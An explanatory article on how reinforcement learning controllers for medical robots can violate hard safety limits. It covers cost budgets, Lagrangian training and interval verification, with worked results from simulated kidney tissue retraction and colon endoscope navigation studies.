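# Hard safety constraint violations by reinforcement learning policies in medical robotics

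## What a hard safety constraint is and how a learned policy controls a medical robot

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Research groups use it to train controllers for medical robots that steer an endoscope or guidewire, pull tissue aside for a surgeon, or hold an ultrasound probe against the skin. The trained controller, called a policy, is usually a neural network. It takes in what the robot measures, such as a camera image or the position of an instrument, and outputs the robot's next movement.

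A hard safety constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment of every procedure, and a state or action that breaks it is a violation. For example, a surgical instrument must not press on tissue beyond a certain force or enter the wall of an artery. A robot can violate a constraint and still complete its task, so a test that records only whether the instrument reached its target will count a run as a success even if the instrument scraped along a vessel on the way.

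### A policy beside a blood vessel

An example with simple, invented figures illustrates the basic terms. A robot holds a blunt instrument whose tip has to travel 20 mm to a target. A blood vessel runs alongside the straight path, 2 mm away.

Ten times a second, the robot's software reads the state, which is all the information available to the policy: the position of the tip, the direction of the target, the distance to the visible vessel wall and the force on the tip. The policy turns this state into an action, here a displacement of at most 0.5 mm in any direction. During training, each action is followed by a reward, a single number set by rules that the developers write: −0.1 for every step, to discourage a slow approach, and +10 when the tip reaches the target. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the tip reaches the target or after 20 seconds (200 steps).

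*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the customary symbols *s* for the state, *a* for the action, *r* for the reward and π for the policy. The discount factor, γ, is a number up to 1, and later rewards count for less when it is below 1. When γ is 1, the rewards add up, so the straight path, which takes 40 steps, earns 10 − 4 = 6. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average total over many episodes.

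At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to random. The training algorithm runs many episodes, nearly always in a simulator, trying different actions and adjusting the network's weights to favour those that earned more reward. The systematic review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) describes surgical simulators that run thousands of copies of a task in parallel on one graphics card. Developers also vary the lighting, the friction and the look of the tissue between episodes, so that the policy does not depend on the quirks of one simulator.

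The method finds improvements through random variation, which is also a reason to keep an untrained policy away from patients. As Puze Liu and colleagues explain in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), random exploration can itself break constraints. Piercing a vessel in a simulator harms nobody. Once training ends, developers typically freeze the weights, after which the policy is a fixed function from states to actions. It contains no written rule about the vessel, so the tip stays clear only if the network's weights happen to produce suitable actions in the states that come up.

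### Hard and soft constraints

A constraint needs a measurable quantity and a limit with a unit, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it held. The usual quantities are force, position and speed.

| Kind of constraint | Unit | Limit for the instrument in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Force | newtons (N) | The tip presses on tissue with at most 2 N |
| Forbidden region | millimetres (mm) | The tip stays at least 1 mm from any vessel wall |
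| Speed | millimetres per second (mm/s) | The tip moves at no more than 5 mm/s |

One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams. Force limits depend on the task. Shahid and colleagues give 2–5 N as the clinically relevant range for grasping and retracting tissue, and cite a robotic ultrasound study that set a maximum of 10 N. They warn against treating either figure as a universal threshold.

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce as hard constraints than others. Speed is easy to limit because the software accepts displacements of at most 0.5 mm, ten times a second, so the commanded speed cannot exceed 5 mm/s whatever the network outputs. Limiting displacement does not limit force in the same way, because the same displacement meets little resistance in loose tissue and a great deal against a taut wall. The forbidden region is also difficult to enforce because the robot controls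 the tip, but the vessel moves with the patient's breathing and pulse.

The Robohub article describes ATACOM, a method that treats the set of permitted states as a surface and lets the policy choose only movements along it, much as a point that always moves along a tangent to a sphere stays on the sphere. It works only with constraints on quantities that the robot controls directly, such as the positions and speeds of its joints. In simulated air hockey, ATACOM kept violations low at every time step while the robots learned, but did not eliminate them. A digital controller acts at intervals, and the robot drifts slightly off the surface in between, though acting more often reduces this error.

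Its inventors also acknowledge that keeping each step safe does not guarantee a safe run when something else is moving. They give the example of an animal that dodges each predator in turn but still ends up surrounded. In surgery, an instrument tip could make only permissible 0.5 mm moves and still enter a pocket of tissue where the patient's next breath leaves it no permissible move.

A soft constraint discourages a violation during training without ruling it out, most often by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Suppose that in one patient in 1,000, a side branch of the vessel lies across the straight path but is hidden from the camera, so nothing in the state distinguishes these patients from the rest. A policy that always goes straight will hit the branch in each of these patients and then continue to the target. If the penalty for contact is 100, contact lowers the policy's average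 total reward by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, from 6 to 5.9. A wider path that avoids the branch takes 44 steps and earns 5.6, so training selects the straight path.

The wider path would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 400. That threshold depends on the reward for speed, not on the anatomy, so it changes whenever a developer adjusts the reward. Shahid and colleagues likewise criticize early work on surgical policies, which relied on penalties alone, because the results depended on how the developers scaled the reward and came with no formal guarantee.

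### An average budget and a limit at every step

One response is to keep harm out of the reward and count it separately. A Markov decision process is the mathematical name for the set-up described so far, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c* to every step, for example 1 if the tip enters the forbidden region and 0 if it does not. The learning problem becomes:

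maximise E[ Σ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ] ≤ *d*

Here Σ adds up the steps *t* of an episode, E takes the average over all episodes, and *d* is the budget, the average cost per episode that the designers will accept. The hard requirement contains no average:

*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = 0 at every step *t* of every episode

A policy can satisfy the budget and still be certain to break the hard requirement in a rare situation. Suppose the hidden branch is present in one of every 1,000 episodes, the policy always strikes it, and each strike incurs a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, which is a tenth of a budget of *d* = 0.01. Over 10,000 procedures the policy would strike about ten vessels and still meet the constraint. The average is low because most patients don't have the branch, but for a patient who does, the chance of a violation is 100%.

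In theory, a budget of zero turns a limit on average cost into a hard constraint, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. In practice, the training algorithm estimates the average from a finite number of simulated episodes, and an anatomy that occurs once in 1,000 cases may be missing from those episodes or from the simulator altogether. If the cost sum is discounted, later violations also count for less. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a contact in the last step of a 200-step episode counts for less than a seventh of a contact in the first.

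Researchers use the word "hard" loosely. Shahid and colleagues write that constrained Markov decision processes turn limits on tissue trauma into hard mathematical constraints, which is true only when the constraint budget is zero and the solution is exact. They also say that one method, safe experience reshaping, makes safety a hard constraint. This method learns the safety boundary from past experience and moves unsafe actions back inside it. But they grade its guarantee as partial in their own table, and they report that it reduced violations in simulated cutting and debridement. The learned boundary can be wrong in situations where the software had little experience.

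Researchers commonly use four methods to try to prevent violations. A reward penalty subtracts from the training score each time the policy breaks a constraint. Constrained training looks for the highest reward among policies whose average safety cost stays within a set limit, for instance by Lagrangian methods, which raise the weight on cost for as long as it exceeds the limit. Formal verification calculates whether any state in a given range would lead the trained network to a forbidden action, for instance by computing bounds on its outputs for whole intervals of input values. A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and changes or blocks any action that would break a constraint. It often uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the instrument may approach the boundary.

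Few surgical studies use the stricter tools. Shahid and colleagues estimate that 20–25% have a simple force or torque threshold, which halts the robot when a sensor reading exceeds it. Unless the threshold is set some way below the safety limit, the robot halts only after exceeding that limit. They estimate that fewer than 3% of applied studies use barrier functions, related stability methods or runtime shields, although one of their tables gives 3–5% for barrier functions alone. These figures are impressions of the literature, precise enough only to show that such safeguards are rare.

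### How far learned policies have come by late 2026

The review by Shahid and colleagues, published in August 2026, found no report of a reinforcement learning policy operating autonomously inside a living person, and most of the work has been done only in simulation.

| Furthest stage of testing | Estimated share of surgical studies |
|---|---|
| Simulation only | 65–70% |
| Phantom (a physical model of an organ or vessel) or rigid bench set-up | 15–18% |
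| Animal tissue outside the body, or varied laboratory set-ups | 8–12% |
| Live animals | 3–5% |
| Clinical use | under 2%, with no autonomous reinforcement learning |

The percentages are again the reviewers' qualitative estimates, and it is unclear how many studies they are based on. The review gives 220 as the number of included studies, but elsewhere as the number of all its references, which include guidelines and legal texts. The main search ended in May 2025, and the reviewers added a few papers from early 2026 by hand. The overall picture is still plausible, and the newer work is consistent with it.

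A policy can perform much worse on a physical robot than in simulation. The review found seven studies that tested the same task in both settings, and the change in success rate on hardware ranged from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 50. The largest loss was for a policy for retracting soft tissue, which succeeded every time in simulation and about half the time on the physical robot. These success rates do not separate failures in which the robot stops harmlessly from failures in which it tears something.

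Recent experiments illustrate these stages. *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution* (2026) describes a guidewire policy that its developers trained in a simulated vascular tree and then ran on a physical robot. For *Vision-Language Procedural Reasoning for Context-Aware Reward Modeling of Robotic Endovascular Guidewire Navigation* (2026), researchers built a vascular phantom and pumped fluid of controlled viscosity through it to imitate blood flow. *EndoRSI* (2026) reports 231 attempts to steer an endoscope through six discarded pig tracheae, 42 of them by human operators for comparison. It records emergency stops separately from ordinary failures, which helps distinguish dangerous attempts from unfinished ones.

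The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced that a reinforcement learning policy trained in its SurRoL simulator had retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal, without further training on the real robot. The announcement describes the performance as stable but does not give forces or a count of boundary crossings, so it is evidence that the policy can perform these tasks but hardly any evidence that it stays within safety constraints.

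The finding that no such policy has operated in people applies only to surgery. In *A fully autonomous robotic ultrasound system for thyroid scanning*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a reinforcement learning policy to move an ultrasound probe across human participants' necks until the thyroid gland came into view. The system kept the contact force between 2 and 4 N and halted the scan if the participant moved significantly. Safety staff supervised, according to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026. A probe on the skin can do far less damage than an instrument inside the body, which helps explain why this application came first.

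Several of the best-known results in autonomous surgery come from imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human experts did in recorded demonstrations, with no reward and no trial and error. SRT-H, a system from Johns Hopkins University, learned this way from videos of surgeons. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that it completed a 17-task sequence from gallbladder removal on all eight specimens, outside any living body. Shahid and colleagues state that SRT-H is not reinforcement learning, but in a later chapter they cite it as a sign that hierarchical reinforcement learning is ready for the next stage of testing. The distinction matters for safety because an imitation policy tends to stay near what surgeons do and becomes unreliable in situations the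 demonstrations did not cover, whereas a reinforcement learning policy may arrive at movements no surgeon would make if the reward favours them.

Imitation policies have gone further in live animals. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) reports that one performed part of an appendectomy in rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, told the system which phase of the operation it was in and could take back control at any moment. The policy completed its part in three of four animals, in 15 to 34 seconds each, and activated the electrosurgical instrument itself. It failed in the fourth because a separate program that enforces the robot's joint limits, a hard constraint, stopped the arm before any command from the policy reached tissue. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), a learned policy grasped and stretched the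 bowel in live pigs while a human controlled a second instrument.

Nordqvist notes that a surgeon at a console steers every da Vinci robot, the most familiar kind in hospitals, and is still answerable for the operation. The usual scale of autonomy runs from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Shahid and colleagues report that 86% of the 49 surgical robots cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2015 and 2023 are at level 1, where the machine only assists. Three reach level 3, where the robot carries out a task and a human steps in when something goes wrong. The FDA has not cleared any system derived from reinforcement learning to act autonomously.

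Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no patient injury traced to a reinforcement learning policy, but so few of these policies have been used on people that this is very little evidence about how safe they are. The closest reports concern a different technology, the TruDi Navigation System, which helps ear, nose and throat surgeons navigate but does not operate the instruments. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a copy of a Reuters investigation from February 2026, states that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added a machine-learning algorithm, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events since. These reports are all unconfirmed and do not establish that the algorithm caused the harm.

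## Tissue retraction beside the spine

Before surgeons can remove a tumour, they often have to pull other tissue out of the way and hold it there, which is called tissue retraction. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon either switches to a third robotic arm to do this or relies on an assistant with a separate instrument. Both add to the surgeon's mental workload, and the task recurs throughout many operations, so automating it is attractive.

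Formal verification of surgical policies began with tissue retraction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained policies to retract the fat around a simulated kidney. For each boundary of the safe area, they then calculated the share of inputs for which a policy would move the instrument across it. Members of the same group later verified 300 policies for steering an endoscope through the colon.

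### The simulated kidney operation

The operation is a partial nephrectomy, in which the surgeon removes a tumour and leaves the rest of the kidney in place. The robot, a simulated da Vinci arm, has to approach the tumour, grasp the fat that covers it and lift the fat to a set location. The researchers assume that preoperative data give the positions of the organs and the tumour.

The policy receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the three coordinates of the instrument tip, the three coordinates of its current target, and the distance between the two. At each step, it either moves the tip 0.5 mm forwards or backwards or keeps it still along each of three axes. The reward rises as the tip gets closer to the target.

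For both the approach and the lift, the researchers defined a safe workspace in which the arm cannot hit hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They ignored collisions with soft tissue near the tumour, and none of their constraints limits force. The reward drops by 1 whenever the tip leaves the workspace or the arm touches an organ. Within either phase, the part of the reward that depends on distance varies by only 0.5, so leaving the workspace never gives a net gain in a single step. The penalty is still only a soft constraint, like other reward penalties.

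Pore and colleagues trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that restricts how much each update can change the policy. They trained one policy with penalties for breaking any of the limits, one with no penalties, and three with penalties for breaking only some of the limits. Learning the whole task took about 800 epochs of 2,000 steps each, or 1.6 million steps.

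The penalties barely affected how well the robot exposed the tumour. The researchers tested each policy from 25 starting positions and scored it by the normalised share of the tumour's surface that a camera could see after the lift. The average score was low in both cases, at 0.41 with penalties and 0.42 without. When the tip grasped the fat close to where the fat is attached, the lift exposed none of the tumour. The reward did not discourage such grasps because it depended on distances, not on whether the tumour became visible.

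### How interval verification works

Running the policy many times can reveal violations, but finding none does not prove that none exist, because the inputs vary continuously and cannot all be tested. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, distinguish falsification, which searches for an input that breaks a rule, from verification, which tries to prove that the rule holds.

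Verifying a policy requires a safety property that a computer can check. Pore and colleagues list 11 such properties, five for the approach and six for the lift, each covering one limit of the workspace along one axis. The approach has no upper limit on the y-axis because there are no obstacles in that direction. The network produces one output for each possible action, and the policy favours the action with the highest output. To prove that the policy never favours a forbidden move within a range of inputs, it is enough to show that some other move always has a higher output.

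The software starts with a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, the range that each number inside the network can take. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 3*a* − 2*b*, and both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible result is −2 and the highest is 3. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 3. The next layer starts from these ranges, and the calculation continues through to the outputs.

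A toy case with one input and two outputs illustrates the rest of the method. Let *x* lie between 0 and 1, let the outputs be *y*₀ = *x* and *y*₁ = 1 − *x*, and let the property be that *y*₀ stays below *y*₁. Over the whole range, both outputs can be anything from 0 to 1, so the comparison is undecided. The software therefore cuts the range into parts and checks each one separately:

| Range of *x* | Range of *y*₀ | Range of *y*₁ | Result |
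|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.8 to 1 | Proved |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Proved |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Undecided |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Violated |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | Violated |

The policy violates the property in at least 40% and at most 60% of the range. Cutting the undecided part into five again narrows this to between 48% and 52%, and another round narrows it to between 49.6% and 50.4%, approaching the true figure of 50%. With several inputs, the parts are boxes instead of intervals. The software adds up the volume of the boxes in which the policy violates the property and divides the total by the volume of the whole input range to get the input-space violation rate.

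A part can also be undecided even though the policy is safe throughout it. If *y*₁ were *x* + 0.1, the property would hold everywhere, but the outputs would range from 0 to 1 and from 0.1 to 1.1, which overlap. With parts narrower than 0.1, the ranges within each part would not overlap, and the property could be confirmed.

In real networks, the calculated ranges are often far too wide, because the calculation does not fully account for how the numbers inside the network depend on one another. In an example from *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020), an output varied by about 0.0091 over the full input range, but the formal tool Neurify calculated a range of 11, some 1,200 times as wide. Dividing the input ranges into smaller parts reduces the error, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Dividing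 each of eight inputs into five parts already produces 390,625 boxes. The paper's faster method runs the network on a few sampled points in each box and takes the highest and lowest results. It estimated the same range at 0.0063, which is too narrow, so it can miss violations. For the kidney task, Pore and colleagues used the formal layer-by-layer calculation.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method requires access to the network's weights but no model of how the robot or the tissue moves. This makes the method easier to apply, but it also means that a proof covers only the policy's choice at a single step. It does not cover a robot arm that overshoots or an organ that has moved since the scan. In the kidney study, Pore and colleagues also write that their policy picks the highest-ranked action "with some stochasticity",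 so the policy could still occasionally pick a forbidden move at random, even if a proof shows that the move never ranks first. A developer could prevent this by making the policy always take the highest-ranked action.

### Results for each limit

The table gives, as percentages, the input-space violation rates of five policies. A dagger (†) marks the limits for which the policy received penalties during training.

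| Limit | Penalties for all limits | No penalties | First three limits only | Middle three only | Last five only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x (spine side) | 24.4† | 91.4 | 0.0† | 14.0 | 86.7 |
| Approach, upper x | 0.0† | 7.6 | 0.0† | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, lower y | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4† | 61.5 | 0.0 | 14.3† | 40.0 |
| Approach, upper z | 0.0† | 29.8 | 100.0 | 0.0† | 32.3 |
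| Lift, lower x | 0.0† | 11.3 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6† |
| Lift, upper x | 0.0† | 20.7 | 0.0 | 0.0† | 0.0 |
| Lift, lower y | 0.0† | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Lift, upper y | 0.0† | 0.0 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Lift, lower z | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0† |
| Lift, upper z | 0.0† | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0† |
| Mean | 3.07 | 27.02 | 14.52 | 19.65 | 15.24 |

Penalties for all limits cut the mean rate from 27.02% to 3.07%. But the result was worst for the limit on the spine's side, where the policy with all the penalties still prefers a forbidden move in almost a quarter of the input range. Pore and colleagues attribute this to the spine being a complex obstacle.

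The mean also depends on which properties the researchers chose to include. No policy violated the lower y limit of the approach or the upper z limit of the lift, even without penalties. Leaving these two out would raise the means to about 3.8% and 33%. Every limit also counts equally in the mean, although hitting the spine is presumably worse than most other ways of leaving the workspace. The researchers suggest giving some properties more weight in future.

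A rate of exactly zero is the most useful result for a hard constraint because it means the policy never ranks the forbidden move first anywhere in the property's range. The policy with all the penalties achieved this for nine of the 11 limits, assuming none of these rates was rounded down to zero.

Results for the policies trained with fewer penalties suggest that safety at one limit can come at the expense of safety at another. The policy trained on only the first three limits has a violation rate of 0% on the spine's side, better than the policy trained on all of them. But its violation rate for the upper z limit of the approach is 100%, meaning that it selects a movement out of the workspace for every input in that range. Pore and colleagues suggest that policies may avoid one boundary in a way that takes them across another, and they call for further investigation.

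Chance is another possible explanation. Training the same network twice from different random starting points can produce quite different policies, and the researchers report a single rate for each policy and limit, with no spread between training runs. The policy that trained on the middle three limits received no penalty for the spine's side, yet its rate there is 14.0%, lower than the 24.4% of the policy that received one. Several training runs of each kind would be needed to tell a real trade-off from chance.

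The researchers also write that the partly trained policies had no violations of the properties used in their training, but their table contradicts this. One of these policies has a violation rate of 14.3% for the lower z limit of the approach, and another has a rate of 1.6% for the lower x limit of the lift, although both received penalties for violating these limits during training.

Training length also matters. After 400 epochs, about half the usual training, a copy of the policy with all the penalties had a mean violation rate of 39.31%, worse than the policy that finished training without any. But longer training does not always make a policy safer. Corsi and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to navigate around obstacles and found that it became less safe late in training, after many successful epochs, because it was learning shorter routes that passed closer to the obstacles. Its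 success rate did not reflect this decline. The violation rate is probably most useful for comparing policies that look equally good by reward or success rate.

### The violation rate as a probability

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability that the policy violates a safety property. This is guaranteed only if the inputs are spread evenly over the property's range. In the toy case, the violation rate is 50%, and so is the probability of a violation if every value of *x* is equally likely. The probability falls to zero if *x* always lies below 0.4, but rises to 100%, twice the supposed upper bound, if *x* always lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

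A trained policy takes similar routes from one episode to the next, so its inputs are unlikely to be spread evenly. Corsi and two colleagues, all of whom also worked on the kidney study, had written a year earlier that the rates do not measure the true probability of a violation because some states come up more often than others. Even if the inputs were spread evenly, the rate would describe a single decision. At 0.5 mm per step, a 50 mm approach along one axis takes at least 100 decisions, and a small risk at each can add up.

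To see which states come up in practice, the researchers ran the policy with all the penalties for 1,000 simulated episodes and compared the states it visited with a map of the states in which it would violate a property. The violating states mostly combined a low position on the y-axis with a fairly large distance from the target, and the policy rarely visited them.

This is good evidence that violations are much less common in ordinary simulated runs than one might expect from a rate of 24.4%. It is weaker evidence about the spine, because the comparison covers only two of the eight inputs, the y-axis position and the distance to the target, and the spine lies along the x-axis. The researchers describe violating states as rare but don't report how many there were, so nobody can use the result to calculate the share of episodes with a violation. Even if 1,000 episodes had no violations,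 each episode could still carry a small risk.

The episodes also took place in one simulated anatomy without unexpected disturbances. On a real robot, a sensor error or a sudden movement by the patient could put the policy in a state it would not have reached by itself. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could be fatal even if rare, and say their tool is mainly useful for identifying hazardous states before anyone runs the policy. They planned to verify the policies during execution, block undesirable actions, and test the policies on physical phantoms.

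### Later work on counting unsafe inputs

Later research has made counting unsafe inputs faster and removed the calculation's assumption that all inputs are equally likely.

The exact method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) checks each box for inputs that violate the property and inputs that satisfy it. If no input violates the property, the whole box is safe, and if no input satisfies it, the whole box is unsafe. If the box contains both kinds of input, the method cuts it in half and checks each half. The researchers proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows an efficient exact method for such problems.

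Exact counting is slow even for very small networks. For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took more than three hours. For networks with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours. The group's approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the range so that each half contains about the same number of known violations, and keeps one at random. It then counts exactly in the small remaining region and scales the result up. For the networks with five inputs, this took about two hours and gave ranges such as 8.42% to 13.2%, with a confidence of at least 99%.

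Much of the same team then developed ε-ProVe, which also lists where the safe regions are. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) report that it took 0.4 seconds on a network whose exact count had taken 234 minutes. It found that 78.5% of the input range was safe, close to the exact 79.1%. The tool is fast because it runs the network on only 3,500 random inputs in each box and labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property. The researchers can then be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of every such box is safe. A box labelled safe can still contain unsafe inputs, so this statistical guarantee doesn't establish a hard constraint.

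*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) removes the assumption that inputs are evenly spread by adding up the probability of each box instead of its volume. Suppose that in the toy case *x* falls in the two proved parts 90% of the time, in the undecided part 4% and in the two violated parts 6%. The probability of a violation is then between 6% and 10%, and dividing the undecided part into smaller boxes narrows the range. Unlike a confidence interval, these limits are certain if the input probabilities are right.

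The method is also fairly quick. Boetius and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a common benchmark set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For one of these networks, with evenly spread inputs, ten seconds of computing on an ordinary desktop machine narrowed the violation rate to between 0.17% and 2.92%, and an hour narrowed it to between 1.12% and 1.75%. An earlier tool needed almost nine hours to calculate the exact rate of 1.43%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, also calculate guaranteed limits on the probability of safe behaviour. They use samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and concentrate the cuts there.

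For surgery, the hard part is estimating how likely each input is. Developers could use simulated episodes, but these may lack rare anatomies, and developers would have to repeat the estimate whenever the policy changed, because a different policy visits different states.

Other researchers use the locations of the unsafe inputs to improve the network. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) penalizes the policy during training according to how much of the area around its current state is unsafe, so the policy can learn from nearby violations without committing them. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety certificates, which are networks trained to identify safe states. The software maps regions that may contain errors, checks individual states from them exactly and trains the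 network on the errors it confirms. Some of the mapped states may be harmless, and checking them only wastes time, but errors outside the mapped regions stay uncorrected.

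## Steering an endoscope through the colon

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a long, flexible tube with a camera at its tip from the rectum to the far end of the large bowel, mainly to look for cancer and early signs of it. The bowel is soft and winding, and too much pressure can perforate its wall. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a perforation rate of 0.1–0.3% during insertion.

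The kidney study's team turned to this task in 2023. This time, they trained thousands of policies and used verification to look for any that never chose a forbidden turn.

### A capsule that steers by brightness

The researchers simulated a small camera capsule inside a colon. The capsule moves at a constant 3 mm/s, and the policy chooses among five steering actions. The software divides the camera image into a four-by-four grid and gives the policy only the brightness of each square, 16 numbers in all.

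Brightness is a rough guide to distance because the light comes from the capsule. A wall close to the camera looks bright, while the lumen, the open channel ahead, looks dark. Earlier systems used a separate program to locate the lumen and steered towards it. This approach fails when an obstruction or a sharp turn leaves the camera facing the wall. The 2023 policies learned from a reward for reaching the end of the colon, without a separate program to locate the lumen.

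Each of the four safety properties forbids a turn towards a bright, and therefore close, wall. If the upper part of the image is very bright, the policy must not turn upwards, and the same rule applies to down, left and right. The coarse grid discards most of the image, but it makes verification practical because it has only 16 values, while a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152.

### Training with a cost budget

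The researchers trained one set of policies with ordinary PPO, the algorithm from the kidney study, and another with a Lagrangian version of it. Lagrangian training turns a constrained Markov decision process into a single score that combines reward and cost:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ *r* ] − λ ( E[ Σ *c* ] − *d* )

As before, *r* is the reward, *c* the cost and *d* the budget for the average cost of an episode. The new symbol, λ, is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that is never negative and sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training alternates between improving the policy π for the current λ and updating λ itself. The usual update is:

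λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( *C* − *d* ) )

Here *C* is the average cost in the latest batch of episodes and η is a small step size. Suppose λ is 0.2, η is 0.001 and the budget is 500. If the latest policy has an average cost of 800, λ rises by 0.001 × 300 to 0.5, so each unit of cost takes half a point off the score. If the next policy has an average cost of 400, λ falls by 0.1 to 0.4. Developers no longer have to guess the right size for a fixed penalty, because the multiplier keeps rising until the policy meets the budget.

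The colon study set a cost budget of 500, which allowed the capsule to touch the wall. Cost accumulates at every time step of contact, so a single collision can use up much of the budget. Because the budget limits only the average across episodes, some episodes can far exceed it. Once the average drops below 500, the multiplier starts to fall, and training penalizes contact less.

Lagrangian PPO met its own standard, an average cost below the budget, after about 300 episodes, while the average cost of ordinary PPO stayed above the budget. Both methods reached high rewards after about 400 episodes, and their policies reached the end of every colon model in every attempt.

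The researchers also compared the length of the capsule's path with the length of the colon's centreline. On the four colon models, the Lagrangian policy's path was 0.81 to 0.92 times as long as the centreline, and the ordinary policy's was 0.86 to 0.99 times as long. They count a shorter path as better, but a path can be shorter than the centreline only if it cuts the inside of the bends, which brings the capsule closer to the wall.

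### Selecting policies by verification

The researchers kept 300 policies for each method from 5,000 trained policies, favouring those that reached the end of the colon most often in 100 consecutive trials and collided least with the walls. They then checked each selected policy against all four safety properties.

| Safety property | Ordinary PPO: policies that violate it (of 300) | Lagrangian PPO: policies that violate it (of 300) |
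|---|---|---|
| No turn upwards when the top is very bright | 300 | 221 |
| No turn downwards when the bottom is very bright | 246 | 198 |
| No turn left when the left side is very bright | 80 | 53 |
| No turn right when the right side is very bright | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that passed all four** | **0** | **3** |

A policy counts as violating a property if the verifier finds even one input in the property's range for which the policy chooses the forbidden turn. Unlike the percentages in the kidney study, the counts therefore don't measure how much of the range is unsafe. A policy with one tiny unsafe region adds 1 to the total, as does one that is unsafe almost everywhere.

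Of 600 policies that had done well in trials, 597 violated at least one safety property. Training with a cost budget, which limits average contact, reduced the number of violating policies for every property, but the number fell by a third for left turns and by less than 4% for right turns. The budget evidently changes what a policy does in common situations without controlling what it does in every situation.

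Three survivors are also fewer than the separate counts would suggest. For Lagrangian PPO, 79 policies passed the first property, 102 the second, 247 the third and 139 the fourth. If passing one property had no bearing on passing another, the expected number of policies that pass all four would be:

300 × (79/300) × (102/300) × (247/300) × (139/300) ≈ 10

The shortfall suggests that policies that avoid one kind of bad turn are more likely to make another. For example, a policy that tends to steer left would usually pass the rule about right turns and fail the one about left turns. The kidney study seemed to show a similar tradeoff between safety at one boundary and safety at another.

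Chance would be a weak explanation if the 300 policies were independent, because three or fewer would then survive only about once in 100 times, but they probably aren't independent. The published learning curves average ten training runs, so many of the policies are likely to be snapshots of the same run at different moments, which resemble one another. Three survivors could even be near-copies of a single policy.

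A success rate of 1% is enough for the researchers' purpose, because a developer needs only one successful policy. But it limits how many safety properties the approach can handle, since only three candidates are left and each further property, such as a rule about moderately bright walls, would remove more.

### Violations at bends and in rare views

The researchers plotted where a policy trained with ordinary PPO broke the rules in one colon model. A large share of the violations were at sharp bends, where a wall is close and the policy most needs to choose the right direction. The plot covers only this policy and this model, so it doesn't show whether a Lagrangian policy's cost budget reduces violations at bends or mainly elsewhere. It does suggest that the violations matter in practice, because the capsule broke rules along its route through the colon. In the kidney study, the policy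 rarely visited the states in which it would break a rule.

The verifier also found that changing a single brightness value could make a policy trained with ordinary PPO choose an unsafe action. In one view with a bright upper part, the policy chose a safe action, but it turned towards the wall when the sixth of the 16 values changed by 0.18. The researchers call this change insignificant. If the brightness values run from 0 to 1, as is common for network inputs, 0.18 is almost a fifth of the full range, though the change affects only one square of 16. Glare on wet tissue could plausibly cause such a change.

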